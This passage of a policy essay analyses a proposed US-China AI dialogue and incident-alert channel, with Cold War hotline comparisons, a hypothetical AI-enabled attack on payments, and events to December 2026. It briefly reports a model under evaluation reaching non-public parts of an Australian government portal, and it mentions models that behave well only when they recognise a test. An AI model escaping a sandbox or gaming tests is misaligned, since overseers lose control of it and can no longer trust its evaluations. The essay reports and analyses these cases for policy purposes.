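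Bessent's notification mechanism is closer to the 1971 agreement. According to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians against nuclear weapons, that agreement required immediate notice when an accident could bring a risk of nuclear war. Applying that threshold required judgement, much like "national security" in Bessent's proposal, and the two superpowers accepted it. FAS notes that they also promised to discuss questions that arose later, and that the agreement had no end date. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Nobody could promise that for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

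The 1988 agreement closed gaps in earlier agreements, which had required advance notice of some strategic missile launches but not all, according to the U.S. Department of State. It sent the notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed in 1987 to create, as the treaty text in Russian Life (2009) shows. These centres are a better example for an AI channel than a line between presidents, because they exchange routine messages between officials and few presidents could make much use of a technical document such as a model card.

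Ruhl would extend advance notice to AI, so that governments would announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. When he wrote in June 2024, American companies had to tell their own government about large training runs. By 2026 the American reviews of frontier models were voluntary, and Trump was determined to win the AI race. Telling China when a big training run started would have revealed how fast American laboratories were moving, so this part of Ruhl's plan had little chance of being adopted.

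A deeper weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI is harder to monitor. The superpowers owned the weapons covered by their agreements and could detect each other's missile launches by radar and satellite, so a false notice would have been easy to expose. Frontier models belong to companies, anyone can run an open-weight model, and satellites cannot detect AI agents. The Cold War agreements are therefore more useful as a guide to procedure than to establishing trust. Two governments can name agencies, agree on languages and keep a line open without being able to verify what the other reports.

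### Hotlines between Washington and Beijing

The US and China already have two well-known crisis lines. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 on a direct link between the two capitals, and a military line followed in 2008, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

Their record is poor. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington line went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China left the military line dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation. After the US shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, Beijing declined US defence secretary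 Lloyd Austin's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

In 2001 the two countries needed to establish quickly where the aircraft had been, what had happened to the crews and whether either side intended further action. The line was meant for such situations, but no one answered. The refusal in 2023 was more deliberate. A government can show anger by not picking up, and if it has no duty to answer, it breaks no promise.

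The cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015 came closer to such a duty. They agreed that each side should give "timely" responses to the other's requests for help on cybercrime, and promised a hotline for problems with those requests. But they set no deadline for responding, and the hotline was part of a wider dialogue that lapsed during Trump's first term.

The lack of a duty to reply does not fully explain this. The US–Soviet memorandum of 1963 did not oblige anyone to reply either, yet leaders used that link during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as Ruhl notes. The Cuban missile crisis had convinced both superpowers that failing to communicate could destroy them. China has apparently never reached that conclusion about its own crises with the US, and a clause in an agreement would not convince it. A duty to reply would still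 help a little, by allowing the official on shift to respond before the leadership has settled its position.

The public record may also understate how often crisis communications succeed, because most are secret and a refused call is more likely to make the news than a quiet success. Ruhl cites one reported success from 2020, when the Chinese military feared an American attack. The top US general, Mark Milley, allegedly assured his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. Godek and Elmgren point to regular talks on military safety at sea as evidence that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it stays narrow and benefits both.

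### An example: an attack on payments in both countries

Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model, runs it on rented computers in a third country and uses it to disrupt payment systems in the US and China on the same day.

If payments failed at banks in both countries, nobody might know at first that AI was involved. The September texts cover only AI incidents, and they do not settle whether suspecting AI is enough to use the channel. Gomez and colleagues also begin by asking whether AI was a cause, but they let officials answer with different degrees of confidence.

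The attack would probably be serious enough to report by any sensible standard, but the announced texts contain no rule for when to report. An hour of serious disruption would trigger a report under the bilateral memo. With a threshold of $1 billion in damage, officials might spend days adding up losses before they knew whether to call.

An American official who decides to call then has to find the right person. The Treasury would be a natural choice on the American side, since it had already worked with banks on AI threats. In Beijing, the call could go to He Lifeng's office, the central bank, the foreign ministry or the internet regulator. The texts name none of these offices, so the official would have to guess.

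The most useful message would be a short statement that payments are also failing in the sender's country and that its government is not behind the attack. It would be especially valuable if the model were Chinese, because American officials might otherwise think Beijing was responsible. The texts do not require such a message or set a deadline for it. If China received one and did not reply, it would not be breaking any commitment.

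Neither government could easily prove its innocence. The two governments could compare when the attacks began and which computers were used, and matching traces would suggest a common attacker. The comparison would also show each government something about how the other's banks had failed. The texts leave open whether the governments would exchange such evidence.

The channel could keep Washington and Beijing from retaliating against each other while the banks repaired their systems, but it would not stop the attack. The model's developer could not switch off the criminals' copy, and the third country, whose police would be best placed to seize the computers, has no part in a bilateral channel.

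Under the texts, this case falls within the channel's subject if AI is involved, and the two countries can discuss it afterwards in the AI Dialogue. For the hours in between, when a mistake would be most dangerous, the texts contain only a promise to set up a channel.

### The arguments over the channel

Supporters of the channel mostly argue that it would prevent misreading. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the mechanism requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Singer called sharing information on threats "an obvious win for both sides". Ruhl imagines an American military system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that nobody had ordered the system's actions.

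A real attacker would send the same message, so one call in a crisis may achieve little. The message is more believable if earlier notices about smaller incidents have proved accurate, but the two sides can't build that record if they reserve the channel for catastrophes. According to FAS, the US wanted the Soviet hotline for emergencies only, whereas Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies. Their advice seems better for AI, because the US and China cannot check most claims in any other way.

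The shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists is a stronger basis for a channel than friendship. As Brown reported, Bessent told The Axios Show that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their open-weight models were. He estimated that the models were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, and said they were "without guardrails" and available anywhere. He said Chinese thinking changed partly when the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent was describing other people's thoughts, and he had an interest in presenting China as newly persuaded. But Elmgren and Koh found independent signs of concern in Beijing. For example, China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They argue that if both governments feel similarly exposed, China has less reason to demand concessions in return for taking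 part.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. A government that reports an attack has disabled a payment system also reveals to a rival that the system can be disabled. A government would rather not report an episode like the Kimi leak to anyone. Senator Blumenthal's fear in May that China would use talks to steal intellectual property also applies to any notice that describes how an American model works. Elmgren and Koh answer that the channel should be voluntary and carry only technical facts about the incident. That protects secrets, but it also lets each side leave out its most embarrassing cases, which may be the ones the other side most needs to know about.

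Companies face the same choice. Lim and Kok note that the proposal gives the private sector no role, although laboratories will often be first to know that something has gone wrong. An American laboratory might hesitate to tell its own government about a flaw if the government could tell Beijing. The bilateral memo recommends confidential reports and no penalties. International civil aviation rules offer some support for this idea, since they require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. But AI companies may suspect each other of espionage, which airlines usually do not. In July, Bessent had also threatened sanctions over distillation, so a Chinese developer would have good reason to doubt that a report about its model would go unpunished.

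Zhou Bo, also at Tsinghua, told China Daily that progress on AI between the two countries could be a useful example for international dialogue. Setting a precedent is the weakest argument for the channel, because there is not yet much to copy. Elmgren and Koh defend a two-country channel because the US and China lead in frontier AI and fewer parties are easier to coordinate, but they leave room for others to join later. Until then, a third country could be the source or main victim of an attack without being told about it.

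The best-supported objection to the channel is that nobody will use it when it matters. Manoj Harjani of RSIS told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily within reach as a confidence-building measure, but he questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively and expected it to do little to reduce competition. Ruhl accepts that China has ignored crisis lines, but sees this as a reason to work harder at a shared habit of using them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also argues that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" first. History supports Harjani's doubt more than Ruhl's hope, since China did not answer Austin's call in 2023 despite decades of contact between the two governments. An AI channel might do better because criminals or faulty machines would cause many of the incidents, giving Beijing less reason to stay silent. Regular test messages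 would be an easy way to find out who responds.

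## What followed, from late September to early December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either government had sent such a message, or that a line for sending one existed. News searches on 6 December found no report that the AI Dialogue had held a separate session in November or that the incident channel had opened. The searches did not cover late November and early December thoroughly, so they could have missed a quiet meeting. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments could count that conversation as the exchange they had promised for November.

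### Beijing's statement and Trump's order

On 28 September, three days after Xi's visit ended, Guo Jiakun was asked at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing whether the AI Dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for that. He also said China was willing to keep talking to the US "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels".

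Guo also called these exchanges integral to the "constructive" relationship that the two presidents had announced. This fits Geopolitechs' earlier view of the Geneva talks, that Beijing values an AI dialogue partly because it supports the wider relationship. That gives China a reason to continue the dialogue while relations are good, even if it produces little, but also makes the dialogue an obvious thing to suspend when relations turn bad.

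The next day Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change he had announced before the summit. The White House announced the order in a fact sheet headed *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*. Chinese officials continued to use "AI".

### What experts wanted from a November meeting

On 6 October the Brookings Institution held a discussion in Washington about how the dialogue could begin. None of the speakers in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) expected a broad agreement. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would give the other limited information about incidents that worried it. They could start with incidents already in the news. Officials would learn little about the incidents, but they would learn how the other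 side judged them, and neither government would have to reveal a secret.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation and more than sort of this unbridled competition". He suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test, since a dangerous model could pass by behaving well only then. He also suggested exchanges on how to build sandboxes, closed computer environments meant to stop a model under test from affecting anything outside.

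An incident in June had already shown the need for better sandboxes. OpenAI said the model that got into an Australian government portal that month did so during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It reached non-public parts of a service for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed records tied to individual patients. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives these details. Sandboxes also look like one of the safer subjects for two rivals to discuss, because a laboratory gives away less by sharing a method for containing a model than by sharing a method for training it.

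James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who had taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage and replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His point about data is hard to answer, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is that arms controllers could use the way they use missile counts.

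Sheehan said two good outcomes of the November meeting would be a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. Chan hoped for both and thought they were feasible. He also thought it was important that the dialogue was official, because Chinese participants needed a "green light from the top". By that standard, the September talks had already achieved something, because Xi had approved the dialogue.

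Meanwhile, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores, compared with about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are a rough guide, and a small gap can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. But in May Bessent had said that China was willing to talk because the US was ahead. If he was right, that motive was weakening. The narrower gap also gave the US more reason to listen, because Chinese laboratories would soon face the same dangers in their own models.

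### Wang Yi's call for global rules

Foreign minister Wang Yi described a more ambitious aim on 23 October. He said China and the US should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI as well as guard against its risks. He also repeated Xi's points from September about the two countries' shared responsibility and about human control.

Wang was speaking in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing, during a forum on global governance. His listeners were John L. Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's board of trustees, and Thomas L. Friedman, a New York Times columnist, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither man represented the American government, so the remarks were a public statement of what China wanted rather than a proposal that Washington had to answer.

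Wang's idea went well beyond an exchange of views and conflicted with Kratsios's opposition to global governance. One argument for it was that rules binding only the US and China do nothing about a criminal in a third country who downloads a model. But the Trump administration did not want such rules for American companies and was unlikely to help write them for everyone.

### Bessent's agenda of 10 November

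Bessent gave the clearest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said that Trump's meeting with Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, which opened eight days later, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

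Neither subject is in the September texts. The first is close to what Sheehan had suggested, and would need the technical specialists who were missing from the known delegations in New York. It was also a slightly awkward subject for the US to propose, because its own pre-release reviews of frontier models were voluntary.

The second subject was a bigger change. In September Xi had called for human control of AI, but neither government's list of results included the phrase. Now the American lead was using nearly the same idea, "human judgment in command". That phrase is no more precise than "human control", but the two governments were at least describing one aim in similar words. China had not publicly confirmed either subject by then, and EconoTimes noted that the Chinese summary of the September agreement listed neither.

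Bessent also described the incident channel slightly differently in November than he had in New York in September, when his threshold for alerts was national security. In the November speech, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said either nation would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". Read literally, this makes the country where a model was built responsible for the warning, but the Chinese government may not know about an incident involving a Chinese open-weight model running in the United States until the Americans report it.

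The speech also showed that the channel was not ready. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the US had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", but reports that the countries were still establishing the channel. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue itself. The White House had described the dialogue as established on 25 September. Both descriptions can be true if the presidents had founded the dialogue but officials had not yet organised it, which seems the most likely situation in mid-November.

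### New chip curbs and the Nvidia affair

Six days after Bessent's speech, and three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department took new steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The steps covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this and quotes Bessent as saying that remote access had now "been curtailed". Amodei had asked for much the same in September, and the administration adopted this part of his programme although it had rejected the slowdown he proposed.

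Just before a meeting meant to advance cooperation on AI, the US tightened the controls that China wanted to reopen, which is unlikely to have helped the dialogue. Chinese officials had already complained about restrictive American economic and trade measures in a video call with Greer in early November. Greer pressed He Lifeng on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026). Sedensky's account of the call does not mention AI.

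Yet the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Xi still spoke there of working with the US on AI safety. McGuire had argued before the New York talks that pressure through export controls would make Beijing negotiate more seriously. The events of November support only the weaker claim that more pressure did not stop China from talking. There is no public evidence that it made China offer anything new on safety.

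A scandal at a US chip company added to the suspicion. A newspaper reported that the company's chief executive had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and the company said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets were compromised. The chief executive resigned before the presidents met. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quoted a prediction that the scandal would "be in the room", but Bessent said afterwards that it had not come up.

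The affair also exposed a disagreement between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Bessent had described their differences, but on 20 November he played them down and said that all officials were following Trump's instructions. Because the Treasury led the AI talks and Commerce controlled the chip restrictions, the disagreement made it harder for China to know how far it could rely on American promises.

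Chips may also have been losing some of their value as leverage. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, but Bessent said few were ordering it while they tried to develop their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". China could still have wanted the better chips that the US refused to sell, so low demand for the H200 does not prove that China had stopped caring about the controls.

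The Board of Trade's inaugural meeting, held by video on 13 November, did help relations. The Chinese Commerce Ministry disclosed the meeting six days later. It showed that the trade officials who had held the first AI conversation in New York, or at least their departments, were still working together while the chip dispute got worse.

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on the sidelines of the APEC summit. It was friendly and lasted about an hour. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In his opening remarks, Trump spoke of Iran, oil shipments, farm goods and the trade balance, so AI probably took up only a small part of the hour.

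Both presidents kept to their earlier positions in public. Trump told the APEC leaders that the US opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports the same positions and Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

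Trump nevertheless said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Catherine Thorbecke reported this in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), along with the Chinese account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports Trump's statement as an agreement to work out joint safety measures, wording that implies the guardrails were still to be developed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint", but it is an aggregator's summary and does not define the term either.

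Trump could oppose global rules and still support joint guardrails, because two governments can agree on precautions without creating an international regulator or giving the UN a role. His position did change slightly. In May he had called joint guardrails only a possibility, and in September he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November he said the two governments had agreed that some were needed, but he had still not named any.

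The official Chinese summary emphasized carrying out what the presidents had already agreed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the key to keeping up the momentum was "concrete action", and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan would be a natural place to set a timetable for the AI Dialogue and give the incident channel an office and a telephone number, but in November it was not clear whether the plan would cover AI.

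### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. On 20 November, back from China, he told CNBC that the two presidents wanted a human to "always be involved" when AI makes a military decision of any kind. He counted this agreement among the trip's major achievements. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

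Bessent described its scope in two ways during the interview. He first applied it to "any" military decision. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose a target by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation it was part of, while the broader version would not.

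The word "involved" is also weak, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that someone set the system's instructions in advance. A missile-defence system may have to fire within seconds, which leaves no time for approval, so armed forces would probably insist on the looser meaning for at least some weapons. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

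The Shenzhen agreement covered far more than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it rested on Bessent's account in a television interview, whereas both governments had put the Lima statement in writing. China's general position that AI must always stay under human control is consistent with what Bessent described, and Beijing had little reason to deny his account. But China could hold that principle without accepting a rule about its armed forces.

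Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. The incident channel was supposed to deal with such attacks. Reuters' account of the interview, as AsiaOne published it, does not mention the US warning China about any of them or asking for its help.

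### Where the Shenzhen results came from

The presidents' conversation about AI probably continued the process begun in September. Both governments had promised another exchange around that time, and Yonhap had suggested in September that they meant the APEC meeting. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. Xi also repeated the message about human control that he had brought to Washington.

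The agreement on military decisions is harder to trace to the talks. Bessent, the American lead on AI, had named human judgment as a subject of the dialogue nine days before the meeting, and he also announced the result, which suggests a link. But neither side's reported list included military AI before the New York talks, the AI passages of the September texts do not mention it, and the known negotiators came from finance and trade.

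The older nuclear statement suggests a simpler explanation. Two leaders who both accepted human control over nuclear weapons could extend the idea to other military decisions in a few minutes, without preparation by the AI Dialogue. The September process probably put AI on the agenda in Shenzhen, and the military point probably came from the presidents themselves or from their earlier positions. No official has publicly said that the dialogue produced it. Trump's guardrails go back at least to the Beijing summit in May.

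An exchange of methods for testing models before release, the subject Bessent had most clearly announced for the dialogue, does not appear in the reports on Shenzhen. An hour-long meeting between the presidents was never a suitable occasion for it, but specialists could have discussed it elsewhere.

### The dialogue and the channel on 6 December

The table follows the public record of both promises from the summit to the date of the latest search.

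| Date | AI Dialogue | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Announced, with the next exchange "by" or "in" November | Both governments agreed to establish it |
| 10 November | Bessent said Shenzhen would advance it | Bessent described it as still being set up |
| 17 November | EconoTimes found no separate date announced | No public information on staff, threshold or procedure |
| 19–20 November | The presidents discussed AI; neither government is reported to have called this a session | No report that it had opened |
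| 6 December | No report of a separate session | No report of contact points, an opening or any use |

The governments had promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" in November, and Trump and Xi arguably did so when they discussed guardrails and human control in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reached an undefined agreement on guardrails and an unwritten one on military decisions. Sheehan and Chan had hoped for a structured dialogue with regular sessions, which would require officials to meet for that purpose. There is no evidence that such a dialogue took place.

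The two governments may have held a session without announcing it. Governments sometimes keep working-level talks quiet, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry took six days to disclose the Board of Trade's meeting. But both governments had presented the AI Dialogue as an achievement of the September summit, so they had a reason to publicise its first proper session. Their silence makes it more likely that no session took place, or that one did but produced nothing they wanted to announce.

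The two governments had not visibly set up the incident channel, but the September announcement set no deadline for it, so they had not broken a promise. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche pointed out that the two countries still lacked shared criteria for sending a notice or responding to one. The channel could exist in secret, as some military ones do, but that would be an odd choice because American and Chinese laboratories would need to know whom to tell about an incident.

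Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Decisions on the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were also pending until then. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".
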